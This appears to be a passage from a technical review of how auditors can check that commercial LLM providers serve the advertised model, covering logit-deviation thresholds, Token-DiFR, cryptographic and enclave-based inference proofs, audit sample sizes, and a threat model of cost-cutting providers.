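The result depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate from little data. Suppose 1% of the honest answers exceed u, or 15 out of 1,500. If the tail is exponential (ξ = 0), setting t₂ at 6.9σ above u gives a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. The same t₂ gives about 5 false alarms in 100,000 if ξ is really 0.1, and about 24 if it is 0.3. With 15 data points, the standard error of ξ is about 0.26, so the auditor could not tell these cases apart.

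The formula also assumes a smooth distribution, but the share for a ten-step answer can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. More importantly, it applies only to further answers of the same kind from the same machines, so it cannot predict what happens when an honest provider changes its attention code or its customers start asking for poems. The one-in-100,000 figure is therefore a reasonable working estimate only for the tested setup. A provider that could lose a contract over a failed audit should ask for a much larger sample of honest answers first.

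### Whether a limit carries over to other machines

Guo and colleagues tested only one type of graphics card. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured how much the choice of card matters by running a 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B on seven types of Nvidia card and comparing the model's internal states. Repeated runs on the same type were identical. Runs were also identical across two versions of the A100, and across two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. The distance between internal states was 0.526 for the A100 and the H100, and 0.496 for the A100 and the A40, which Nvidia sells as the same generation as the A100.

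Cankaya then changed one software setting at a time and compared each effect with the difference between an A100 and an H100. The first figure is for processing a finished text, and the second is for generating text token by token.

| Change | Size relative to the hardware difference |
|---|---|
| Another 4-bit weight format | 26.7 and 21.0 |
| Another implementation of attention | 10.5 and 5.0 |
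| Another batch size | 1.08 and 1.03 |
| Splitting the model over more cards | 0.90 (finished text only) |

Number formats had the largest effect overall, followed by the attention code and then the type of card. This ranking helps an audit that looks for FP8. But a provider can have honest reasons to switch to another implementation of attention, and the switch changes the numbers far more than a new type of card does. Updating Nvidia's CUDA software from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, while going from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the internal states by 1–5%.

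These figures compare finite-precision runs with one another, whereas Guo and colleagues compare each run with an FP32 reference. Two honest servers can round in different directions and still be about equally far from that reference. Guo and colleagues' thresholds may therefore carry over from one card to another better than one would expect from Cankaya's distances, at least when the cards run the same code in the same format. Guo and colleagues did not test this. A provider with several kinds of chip would need either a setup run for each kind or a single setup run that pools them all.

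Yao and colleagues pooled measurements from four card types, the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100, to find how much the results of each operation in a model differed across them. For language models, the limits they derived were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst case that rounding theory allows. The limits produced no false alarms, and none of the group's attacks passed, even when the limits were loosened threefold. However, the tests ran in FP32, where honest runs differ much less than in BF16. Checking single operations also requires access to the intermediate results.

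### Token-DiFR

The best evidence on how honest variation affects detection comes from Karvonen and colleagues. In their Token-DiFR method, the provider and the checker share a seed, so both add the same random number g to each token's logit. At each position of the returned text, the checker uses its own copy of the model to find the token t̂ that it would have picked itself. If the provider returned t*, the score is

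δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

where ℓ stands for the checker's logits and T for the temperature. The score is zero if the two tokens are the same.

In the earlier example, the reference model's totals were 12.941 for "because", which the server wrote, and 12.973 for "since", so the score is 0.032, which rounding could easily explain. If the server had written a word with a total of 9.3, the score would have been 3.673, which rounding rarely produces. A token that the checker's top-K or similar filter excludes would get an infinite score, so Karvonen and colleagues cap all scores. They average the scores over a batch of tokens and flag the batch if the average is too high.

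To learn which scores count as too high, they generated roughly 400,000 to 800,000 tokens per setup from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The honest runs used BF16 on H200 and A100 cards, with the model on one card or split over four, and served it with either vLLM or the HuggingFace library. Only scores above the pooled honest range counted as suspicious, so a provider was not penalised if its setup happened to match the checker's unusually well.

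For the two 8-billion-weight models, pooling made almost no difference. The method detected 4-bit weights or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect FP8 cache rounding, in which the server stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens in eight bits.

Faults were harder to detect in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table gives a score for how well the method separated each fault from the honest runs at false-alarm rates below 1%. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

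| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The method needs many tokens because most of them carry no information. Even with 4-bit weights, the server picked the same token as the checker 93% of the time.

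How the scores are summarised also affects which errors a test can detect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens in 1% of steps. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could not detect the bug from the average score. When they set all but the most extreme scores to zero before averaging, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Changing the cap on the scores could reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold. They recommend running several tests side by side, since a summary that works well for rounding can miss a rare bug. Guo and colleagues' rule also relies on rare large deviations. An auditor who receives the whole LDD could apply several rules to it.

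These detection rates are not directly comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, because Karvonen and colleagues accept a false-alarm rate a thousand times higher and judge a batch of tokens instead of a single answer.

### When honest software looks like cheating

One of the honest runs was a problem. The table shows scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B against the checker's copy, which ran on vLLM with an H200. The score columns omit tokens that the checker's filters excluded, and the last column covers those tokens.

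| Run | Mean score | 99th percentile | Matching tokens | Excluded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, H200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| vLLM, A100 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 97% | 0.11% |
| HuggingFace, H200 | 0.06 | 2.26 | 95% | 0.24% |
| vLLM, H200, FP8 cache | 0.02 | 0.52 | 96% | 0.40% |
| vLLM, H200, 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 | 93% | 1.14% |

The HuggingFace run used the advertised weights in the advertised format. Karvonen and colleagues describe its largest deviations as similar in order of magnitude to those from FP8 cache rounding. By mean score and 99th percentile, its deviations exceeded those from both the FP8 cache and 4-bit weights. The 4-bit model remained detectable, partly because the checker's filters excluded far more of its tokens. But when Karvonen and colleagues included the HuggingFace run in the honest pool, they could no longer reliably detect the FP8 cache.

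Karvonen and colleagues therefore left HuggingFace out of the main analysis, judging deviations of this size too large to count as noise. They kept the A100 run, although its mean score equalled that of the FP8 cache and its 99th percentile was slightly higher. Both decisions are defensible, but neither follows from the data alone. The researchers acknowledge that the end user must decide which differences between implementations are acceptable.

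They could not tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or the serving software caused the variation. Token-DiFR makes the checker use the provider's tokens but not its choice of experts, and differences in expert choice were a large source of noise in Ma and colleagues' training experiment. Guo and colleagues' scheme makes the checker use both, so it may have less trouble with mixture-of-experts models.

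Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five public services that sold Llama-3.1-8B in November 2025, using greedy decoding to avoid needing a shared seed. Groq's scores were between those of the BF16 and FP8-cache baselines, which fits the near-BF16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow, which had advertised FP8, was close to the FP8 baseline. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra wrapped the customer's message in an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their deviation. Both would have failed a limit calibrated on the current template, and the customer would still not know whether they had rounded the weights.

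### A limit as part of the contract

A better statistical test would help in some of these cases, but not where honest variation and cheating have the same effect. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) put five kinds of rounding and scaling faults into the last stage of 8-bit matrix multiplications. Each fault moved a result by at most one BF16 spacing, the gap between two neighbouring representable numbers. Two correct programs can also differ by one spacing, so any tolerance that accepts both programs also accepts the faults. Four of the five faults passed every check in the test suite. But when Chen gave the two programs different inputs, the results often differed by 68 to 35,571 spacings. The study covers single layers of one small model, but the same reasoning applies to an LDD. The audit can show that a run stayed within the limit, but it will pass every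 shortcut whose effect is no larger than that of the honest setups used for calibration.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for chains of AI calls whose outputs vary in meaning. A checker reruns a step several times, uses numerical representations of the answers' meaning to measure how far the original is from the new ones, and accepts the original if the distance is within a fixed limit. This worked well against answers copied from unrelated questions, but it accepted 27 of 29 confident, wrong answers to the right question, and more reruns did not help. Honest reruns were typically 0.088 from the original answer, while the limit was 0.608 because it had to accommodate the most variable questions.

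Alimoğlu then set a separate limit for each question, based on how much its reruns differed. With five reruns, this caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best fixed limit that also accepted all the honest answers caught 9. But with only three reruns, the separate limits rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. These are small samples, and distances between meanings behave differently from distances between logits. Still, the result casts doubt on using one t₁ and t₂ for every prompt, since honest servers also deviate more on open-ended prompts than on factual ones. Guo and colleagues' auditor could calibrate one pair for mathematics and another for fiction, which would take much less computation than rerunning every audited answer several times.

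Another option is to base the limit on harm instead of noise. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues for handling calculation errors in AI chips, with thresholds set to allow an accuracy loss of 0.5% and a small increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A customer who cares only about quality might prefer such a limit. But it would also let a provider charge for BF16 and serve FP8 whenever the loss was small enough, which is one of the practices the audit is supposed to expose.

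The line between noise and breach is therefore partly a contractual choice. Karvonen and colleagues suggest making that choice explicit by running one reference setup, applying a known change such as FP8 cache rounding, and tolerating any deviation no larger than the one it causes. This is simple and doesn't require a collection of honest machines. But FP8 cache rounding also saves the provider memory, so a customer who accepts a limit based on it in effect allows the provider to use it.

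A useful contract would list the permitted chips, serving programs, and number formats for the weights, activations and cache. It would also fix the thresholds before the model generates the answers they apply to, as Yao and colleagues do by committing to theirs, and specify who repeats the setup run after a software update. Without that last term, a provider that installs a faster attention routine could fail its next audit while running exactly the model it advertised.

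## Proving the deviation for an audited answer

Such a contract sets limits on the LDD, but an outside auditor cannot compute the LDD for a closed model because only the provider has the weights and the recorded logits. The provider therefore has to compute it and prove that it did so correctly. Guo and colleagues write the whole calculation as one short program.

### The program, line by line

The program has five public inputs, and the auditor has all of them before it asks for the audit: the model commitment ψ_M, the logit commitment ψ, the prompt x, the answer y and the token count T. The provider supplies the private inputs, which are the reference model, the random string r and the recorded logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N. The program then does the following, where a star marks values from the reference model:

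1. Hash r with the recorded logits and compare the result with ψ. Hash the reference model and compare the result with ψ_M. Stop if either differs.
2. Compute the first state h₀* from the prompt.
3. Run the continuous part of the reference model on its last state, which gives the reference logits ℓᵢ*.
4. Compute the distance δᵢ = Dis(ℓᵢ, ℓᵢ*).
5. Repeat the server's decision from the recorded logits, dᵢ := S(ℓᵢ, r).
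6. Feed dᵢ into the reference model to get its next state, and go back to line 3 until all N steps are done.
7. Turn the decisions into a text and a token count. Stop if they differ from y and T.
8. Output the distribution of δ₁, …, δ_N.

The check against ψ stops the provider from swapping in better logits once it learns of the audit. The check against ψ_M stops it from checking a substitute model's logits against that same substitute. Without line 7, the provider could commit to an honest run that produced text other than the audited answer.

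Line 7 also catches the simplest form of overbilling, in which the server used 2,000 hidden tokens and reported 3,000. The provider could instead add 1,000 invented tokens to the record to make the count match. The program would then run the reference model over the invented tokens too, and the recorded logits there would have to be close to the reference logits. The provider could achieve this by running the advertised model over the invented tokens in one parallel pass. But line 5 would also have to draw exactly those tokens from those logits and r, which is very unlikely for 1,000 tokens in a row.

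The auditor applies the thresholds t₁ and t₂ to the LDD afterwards, so the program does not include them. If the proof is invalid, the auditor returns no verdict. A more secretive provider might prefer a version that takes the thresholds as public inputs and outputs only "pass" or "fail".

### What stays hidden

The auditor learns the LDD and that it came from data matching both commitments, but doesn't see the weights, the logits, the seed, the expert selections or the hidden reasoning tokens.

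Some information can still leak. If the program outputs the number of steps at each distance, an auditor can add them up to get N. In a mixture-of-experts model, N depends on the number of layers with experts, so the auditor could work out how many such layers there are from a few audits. Outputting rounded shares instead of counts would avoid this. The time a proof takes can also reveal the size of the model, which is why Song requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on secrets.

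Guo and colleagues want to hide the model's architecture too, which restricts how the provider can write the program. The auditor, or someone it trusts, must read the source code to know what the program does, and that reader would learn the architecture if the code contained it. The provider therefore needs a general program that reads the architecture as private data, and the commitment ψ_M has to cover that data.

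### Running the program in an enclave

Guo and colleagues' prototype runs the program, with its FP32 reference model, in a TDX enclave on an ordinary Intel processor. The processor signs a statement identifying the program and its output, and this signed statement serves as the audit proof.

The audit took about 400 times as long as inference on graphics cards for Llama-3-70B and Qwen3-32B, 800 times for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 900 times for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the original answer took ten seconds, the audit would take between 67 minutes and two and a half hours. Guo and colleagues assume that the auditor checks fewer than one request in 100,000. At that rate, the audits would take less than 1% as much machine time as the service, and they would run on cheaper machines.

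*IMMACULATE* permits any method of proving that the program ran correctly, including a zero-knowledge proof, but it tests only an Intel enclave, which is trusted hardware. The list of contributions is therefore accurate in claiming only independence from GPU-based TEEs, while the abstract and conclusion go too far in claiming detection "without trusted hardware".

The prototype still has an advantage over running the entire service in enclaves, because only the machine that performs audits needs protection and the provider can serve customers from any chip. A provider with a few graphics cards that support TEEs could reserve them for audits, and they would probably be far faster than the prototype's processor. Llama-3-70B would require more than one card, since it needs 280 GB in FP32.

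The auditor has to trust the chip maker's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. That trust is hard to justify here, because the provider being audited owns the machine and can open it. A provider that extracted a signing key could sign any LDD it wanted.

### Why cryptographic proofs use integers

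A cryptographic proof, which needs no trusted chip, should be succinct, meaning short and quick to check. For a closed model it should also be zero-knowledge. Several recent systems are succinct but not zero-knowledge.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than doing it. Suppose a provider claims that Y = WX, where all three are 5,000 × 5,000 matrices. Computing the product in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random row vector v and compare vY with (vW)X, which takes 75 million. If Y is wrong anywhere, the two results almost certainly differ. Lim and Yong point out that this test, known as a Freivalds check, needs the weights W. Modern proof systems use related methods that work on committed weights the checker never sees.

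These methods calculate with integers modulo a prime number, so a sum that reaches the prime wraps around. If the prime were 97, the false equation 60 + 40 = 3 would hold, because 100 leaves a remainder of 3. The prime in Solberg's system, Sable, is about 2.1 billion, so its proofs also have to show that no intermediate sum gets large enough to wrap around. The proof handles functions such as the exponential by looking up values in a fixed table. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 108 billion lookups.

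Floating-point arithmetic is hard to prove this way because every addition rounds its result. The proof would need extra equations for each rounding and would have to follow the chip's exact order of operations. Most systems therefore convert the model to integers and prove the integer computation.

The first such proofs for language models were slow. zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to the 13-billion-weight model, in addition to the 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that proving took 388.3 seconds, though the proof was only 183 kB and took 2.36 seconds to verify. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues concentrated on smaller models. According to Solberg, their system produced a proof for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor.

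### Proving a sample of the layers

Lim and Yong's Sampled Layerwise Proofs, published in September 2026, reduce the work by proving only part of each run. They cut the model into chunks of roughly half a layer, which gives 47 chunks for the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama and 163 for Llama-2-70B. The procedure is:

1. The provider runs the integer model and commits to the values that pass between every pair of neighbouring chunks.
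2. Only then does a random challenge select some of the chunks.
3. The provider proves that the selected chunks computed their outputs correctly from their inputs and the committed weights. It always proves the first and last chunks too, because they connect the run to the prompt and the answer.
4. The verifier recomputes the selection, checks that the commitments cover the whole model, and checks every proof.

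Neighbouring chunks share one commitment, so the provider must use each chunk's output as the next chunk's input. The table shows the resources used for a single TinyLlama run with room for eight tokens. The times exclude the 88 seconds it took to run the integer model.

| Randomly selected chunks | Chunks proved | Commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of selecting one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
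| 0 | 2 | 62.5 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 7 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

For Llama-2-70B, also with room for eight tokens, committing to all the boundaries and proving five chunks took 1,259 seconds. The proof was 4.34 MiB, and the verifier checked it in 46.3 seconds without the weights. Running the integer model took much longer, 48,706 seconds (about 13.5 hours), because that part of the software used a single processor thread.

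Three of the five chunks were random choices from the 161 in the middle of the model. If exactly one of those 161 was wrong, the chance of selecting it was 3/161, or 1.9%. In general, if b of M chunks are wrong and the challenge selects s of them, the chance of selecting at least one wrong chunk is

1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With half of the 161 chunks wrong, three selections would find one about 87% of the time. A provider that used the wrong weights throughout would be very likely to fail.

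However, a provider that has to prove only a few audited answers has a better strategy. It could serve everyone from a cheap model and, when an audit arrives, run the committed model correctly over the cheap model's answer. It would then change only the values that enter the last chunk, so that this chunk produces the tokens the customer received. The last chunk would be correct for its altered input, and only the chunk before it would be wrong. Lim and Yong note that an attacker can compute a correct final chunk from a fabricated input, though they do not claim that every false answer needs only one bad chunk. When audits are rare, the auditor should therefore plan with the 1.9% figure and ask for all the chunks if it can wait.

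Proving several answers together saves a lot of time, because most of the work depends on the weights rather than the number of tokens. Lim and Yong packed twelve short TinyLlama requests into one run and proved them in 181.9 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for twelve separate proofs. The twelve requests share the same selected chunks, so they don't count as twelve independent checks.

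The prototype is not zero-knowledge, so it could reveal information about secret weights. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol commercially.

### Proving every layer

Solberg's *Sable* (November 2026) proves the whole run, including every generated token, the stopping rule and any random sampling. The sampling seed depends on a random number from the client, so the provider can't try seeds until it finds one it likes, although it could still refuse to answer. The measurements below come from one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 card, with verification on a single processor core.

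| Model | Tokens | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 668.7 s | 476.7 MiB | 55.8 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 265.7 s | 219.5 MiB | 29.5 s |

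The first proof in the table costs 6.4 cents at a rental price of $2.50 per hour. It took about 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and about 90 times as long as running an FP8 version on SGLang. The model generated only 16 of the 4,096 tokens, and the rest were the prompt. Generating a token takes far longer than processing a prompt token, but proving either one takes about the same time, so the ratio would be lower for a long answer to a short prompt.

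These ratios are much lower than the 400 to 900 times that Guo and colleagues measured in their enclave. The comparison is rough, since the two groups used different workloads and the enclave ran FP32 on an ordinary processor. Still, cryptographic proofs no longer require too much extra computation to be used for occasional audits.

Sable is also not zero-knowledge, and it suits only open weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in the same month, hides the weights. It proved 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each for Llama 4 Maverick in 223 seconds on one H100. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. By default, each proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of its window. An optional setting checks every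 token of a stored answer against a looser criterion. Neither setting checks random sampling.

None of these systems computes an LDD. Adding the distances should be fairly easy, since comparing logits takes very little arithmetic next to running the model. Checking a compact record against ψ would also take little time. A 1,000-token answer from Llama-3-70B needs 80 kB of token numbers, and proving the hash of that much data would take a few milliseconds at Solberg's rate for BLAKE3. Proving the hash of the full logits, which take up 256 MB, would take about 11 seconds.

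### A proof about a different model

The larger problem is that the proof concerns the integer model. If a provider serves a BF16 model and later proves a run of the integer version on the same prompt, the proof is not evidence that the floating-point run took place, as Lim and Yong state. The auditor still has to set a tolerance, now for how closely the integer model must match the BF16 model.

The table shows how often the integer versions have the same most likely token as the original model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The original is FP32 for TinyLlama and BF16 for the others. The last column gives the increase in perplexity.

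| Model | Version | Same top token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Lim and Yong's integers | 84.8–84.9% | +8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sable's integers | 86.3% | +8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | FP8 | 95.5% | +0.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Sable's integers | 82.4% | +6.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 | 94.8% | +0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Sable's integers | 88.7% | +1.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | 95.9% | +0.3% |

In all three Qwen models, the integer version is further from BF16 than FP8 is, which is a serious obstacle to using an integer model as the reference in Guo and colleagues' scheme. An honest BF16 server would already show large distances from the integer reference, and an FP8 server would probably show similar ones. Neither Solberg nor Lim and Yong measured an LDD against their integer models, but the gap is clearly too large for thresholds calibrated on an FP32 reference. A much smaller substitute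 model might still be detectable.

The average KL divergence between the integer and FP32 versions of TinyLlama was 0.118, about 185 times the 0.00064 that Ma and colleagues found between two floating-point programs running the same dense model. The models and texts were different, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Keeping more bits for some values can reduce the deviation. Lim and Yong's first TinyLlama version kept only 12 bits for the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its results. Given the same text, this integer model agreed with the FP32 model on 16% of tokens. Keeping about 24 bits raised agreement to around 90% on their 16 test prompts. Solberg traced about a third of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B to rounding two inputs of the attention operation to 8 bits. Using 12 bits there would remove that third of the gap, but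 Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384.

Even for the integer version, Lim and Yong's proofs accept a small range of values in the normalization layers, and they have not shown that every value in that range leads to the same tokens. When they reran the integer model with the same input on a graphics card, 4 of 20 runs produced different tokens, which they attribute to the order of floating-point operations.

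A provider could avoid the fidelity question by serving the integer model to its customers. The auditor would need no LDD, since the proof would cover the exact run that produced the answer. Solberg wrote a program to serve the integer model. With one request at a time, it generated 27.5 tokens per second for Qwen2.5-32B, slightly more than FP8 on SGLang. With 32 requests, it reached 79% of the FP8 speed, and the wait for the first token was 2.7 times as long. Customers would get a slightly weaker model, which scored 81.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for BF16.

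Song's scheme keeps the floating-point model, since it checks single operations against the server's recorded inputs. The provider proves for a random sample of operations that each output is within the allowed rounding error. The tradeoff is a looser guarantee, since with the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every answer and still pass. Song argues that common forms of cheating, such as rounding every weight to fewer bits, affect nearly all of the computation. Lowering the share a provider could skip from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and take about 6.6 times as long. Proofs are slow even for a small model with 0.6 billion weights, where one with 153 samples took 450 seconds.

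### Rerunning the model with the weights

An auditor that has the weights does not need a proof. The provider sends r and the recorded logits to the auditor, which runs the program itself. The auditor checks the hash against ψ, runs the recorded tokens through the reference model in one parallel pass using the recorded experts, and computes the distances.

This takes far less compute than the other options. In Solberg's measurements, BF16 software on a single card read a 4,096-token prompt with Qwen2.5-32B in 0.72 seconds, about 1/130 of the time needed for the proof for the same number of tokens. *TopLoc* (2025), which describes a scheme for checking open models, reports that such a check can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. An FP32 reference run would take longer, and its weights, at about 130 GB, would fit on two of Solberg's cards.

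The auditor needs access to everything the model read and wrote, including any hidden system prompt and reasoning. This is acceptable for many open models. For example, Moonshot AI could use this method to audit the companies that sell access to Kimi K2, because it already has the weights. It would get a distance for each answer, whereas its current vendor test compares behaviour over many requests.

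To let an auditor rerun a closed model directly, the provider would have to hand over its weights, which the auditor could leak. Guo and colleagues therefore reject direct reruns for commercial services. A provider might allow a rerun on its own premises, but the auditor would then have to trust the provider's machines or bring its own.

A rerun also convinces only the auditor and those who trust the auditor, unless the weights are public. If they are, the auditor can publish r, the recorded logits and the provider's signed commitment, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Their distances may differ slightly because their hardware rounds differently. In FP32 these differences should rarely affect the verdict, but an answer very close to the limit could still be disputed, and some schemes for open models include a procedure to settle such disputes.

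## Auditing a random sample, and what is assumed about a dishonest provider

An audit proof takes hundreds of times as much computation as the answer it covers, so an auditor can check only a tiny share of a provider's traffic. Guo and colleagues argue that a small random sample is enough. Cheating on one request saves very little money, so a provider that cheats for profit has to do it often, and an auditor who keeps sampling will eventually check some of the dishonest answers.

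### How many audits are enough

Suppose a provider cheats on a share α of its requests, and an audit flags a dishonest answer with probability d. A random audit then produces a flag with probability αd. If the audits are independent and honest answers never cause a flag, the provider passes N audits in a row with probability (1 − αd)^N. Setting this equal to η, the highest probability of evasion that the auditor will accept, and taking logarithms gives

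N = log η / log(1 − αd)

For 95% confidence, η is 0.05. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the detection rate is 1%, αd is 0.001 and the auditor needs about 3,000 audits, or about 30,000 if the provider cheats on only 1% of requests. When αd is small, N is close to 3/(αd), so halving either the cheating share or the detection rate doubles the number of audits needed.

| Detection rate | Audits at 10% cheating | Audits at 1% cheating |
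|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 5% | 600 | 6,000 |
| 95% | 30 | 310 |

Detection rates of 1% and 5% are typical of FP8 rounding, and 95% is typical of a much smaller model.

The formula does not include the provider's total traffic, so 3,000 random audits are as informative about a billion requests as about a million. But traffic does affect how much machine time the audits take relative to the service itself. Guo and colleagues assume that fewer than one request in 100,000 is audited, which at 3,000 audits a day requires more than 300 million daily requests. For a service with a million requests a day, the same audits would take 1.2 to 2.7 times as much machine time as the service itself, because the prototype is 400 to 900 times slower than ordinary inference. If each answer originally took ten seconds, 3,000 daily audits would keep about 140 to 310 enclave machines busy around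 the clock.

### Allowing for false alarms

Honest answers occasionally cause a flag. At the estimated false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, an honest provider that faces 3,000 audits a day would get at least one flag on 3% of days and in about 59% of months. Guo and colleagues therefore reject a provider only if it gets four or more flags in a day.

An honest provider can expect 0.03 flags a day. The probability of four or more is about 3 in 100 million, well under one in ten million. A provider that cheats on 10% of requests, with a detection rate of 1%, can expect three flags a day. Its probability of getting at least four is

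1 − e⁻³ (1 + 3 + 3²/2 + 3³/6) ≈ 0.35

The auditor therefore catches this provider on about 35% of days. The probability that the provider goes undetected for a 30-day month is 0.65³⁰, or about two in a million.

How well honest providers are protected depends on the false-alarm rate, which was estimated by extrapolation. If the true rate were 24 in 100,000, which a sample of 1,500 honest answers could hardly rule out, an honest provider would fail on about 0.6% of days, or at least once in about 17% of months.

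The rule also rarely catches less frequent cheating. A provider that cheats on 1% of requests can expect 0.3 flags a day. It reaches four flags on only 0.027% of days, so it has a better than 99% chance of getting through a month without being rejected. This is mostly because the count resets every day. If the auditor added up the flags for a month and rejected the provider at ten, an honest provider would fail in about 4 months out of 100 million, and the auditor would catch the 1% cheater in about 41% of months.

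A sequential test doesn't need a reset. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, check token counts with a running score that starts at 1 and never falls below 0. It rises with evidence against the provider and falls with evidence in its favour. If the provider is honest, the score doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every answer.

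The auditor could apply the same idea to flags, multiplying the score by 10 after each flag and by 0.99991 after each pass, and rejecting the provider when the score reaches ten million. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, an honest provider would have at most about a one-in-ten-million chance of ever failing. At 3,000 audits a day, the test would catch a 10% cheater in under three days on average and a 1% cheater in about 40 days.

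### When audits are not independent

All these calculations assume that every audit has the same chance of hitting a dishonest answer, whatever the other audits found. Real faults often come in clusters. One of the three bugs in Anthropic's postmortem sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too.

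An auditor who used a single account could easily have missed a fault like this. If a fault affects every request from 10% of accounts and none from the others, 3,000 audits through one account have a 90% chance of hitting no faulty answers. The auditor has to spread the audits over many accounts, regions, sales channels and times of day. Even then, 3,000 audits spread evenly over a day are only 125 an hour, so a short episode would probably produce no flags.

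Dependence can also hurt an honest provider. The figure of 3 in 100 million assumes that the four flags are independent accidents, but a new attention routine could make thousands of honest answers noisier at once and cause all four. An auditor who sees a sudden cluster of flags should ask about software changes before calling it fraud.

### The threat model

Guo and colleagues assume that the provider is rational and wants money. It may cut its computing costs or inflate its bills, but it will not spend extra to serve an altered model. They also assume that the auditor is honest. Their guarantee depends on several further conditions:

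- The provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. The number of audits grows in inverse proportion to the cheating share. If a provider altered one answer in a million, the auditor would need about three million audits for 95% confidence, even with a perfect detection rate.
- The provider cannot tell an auditor from a customer. If it can, it may treat the auditor better, and the sample will not represent what customers receive.
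- The provider keeps its records until the period for requesting an audit ends. Without the recorded logits, nobody can compute the LDD or check the commitment.
- The auditor issues the challenge only after the commitment is fixed. Otherwise the provider can take the challenge into account when it decides what to commit to.
- The auditor has a rule for refusals. Without one, a provider can avoid a bad result by not responding.

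Assuming that a dishonest provider has only financial motives excludes sabotage. A government or an intruder might be willing to pay to change the answers that a few particular customers receive, and random audits of the whole service are a poor defence against that.

The auditor also has to be able to prove to outsiders, such as a court or a customer, that the commitment arrived before the challenge. Lim and Yong require an authenticated service to record the commitment before any challenge is available. They point out that a timestamp on the challenge alone does not show when the commitment became binding. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for networks of independent computers, uses verifiable random functions for a similar purpose. These functions produce values that nobody can predict but anyone can check afterwards, so the party coordinating the network cannot influence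 which results the checkers sample.

### The 10% floor

Guo and colleagues give no evidence for the 10% figure. *API-TAIL* (2026), which introduces a test based on returned text, treats low substitution rates as the economically relevant case because they save money while leaving most answers unchanged. But a lower rate also saves less money, so this argument doesn't settle how often a dishonest provider would substitute another model.

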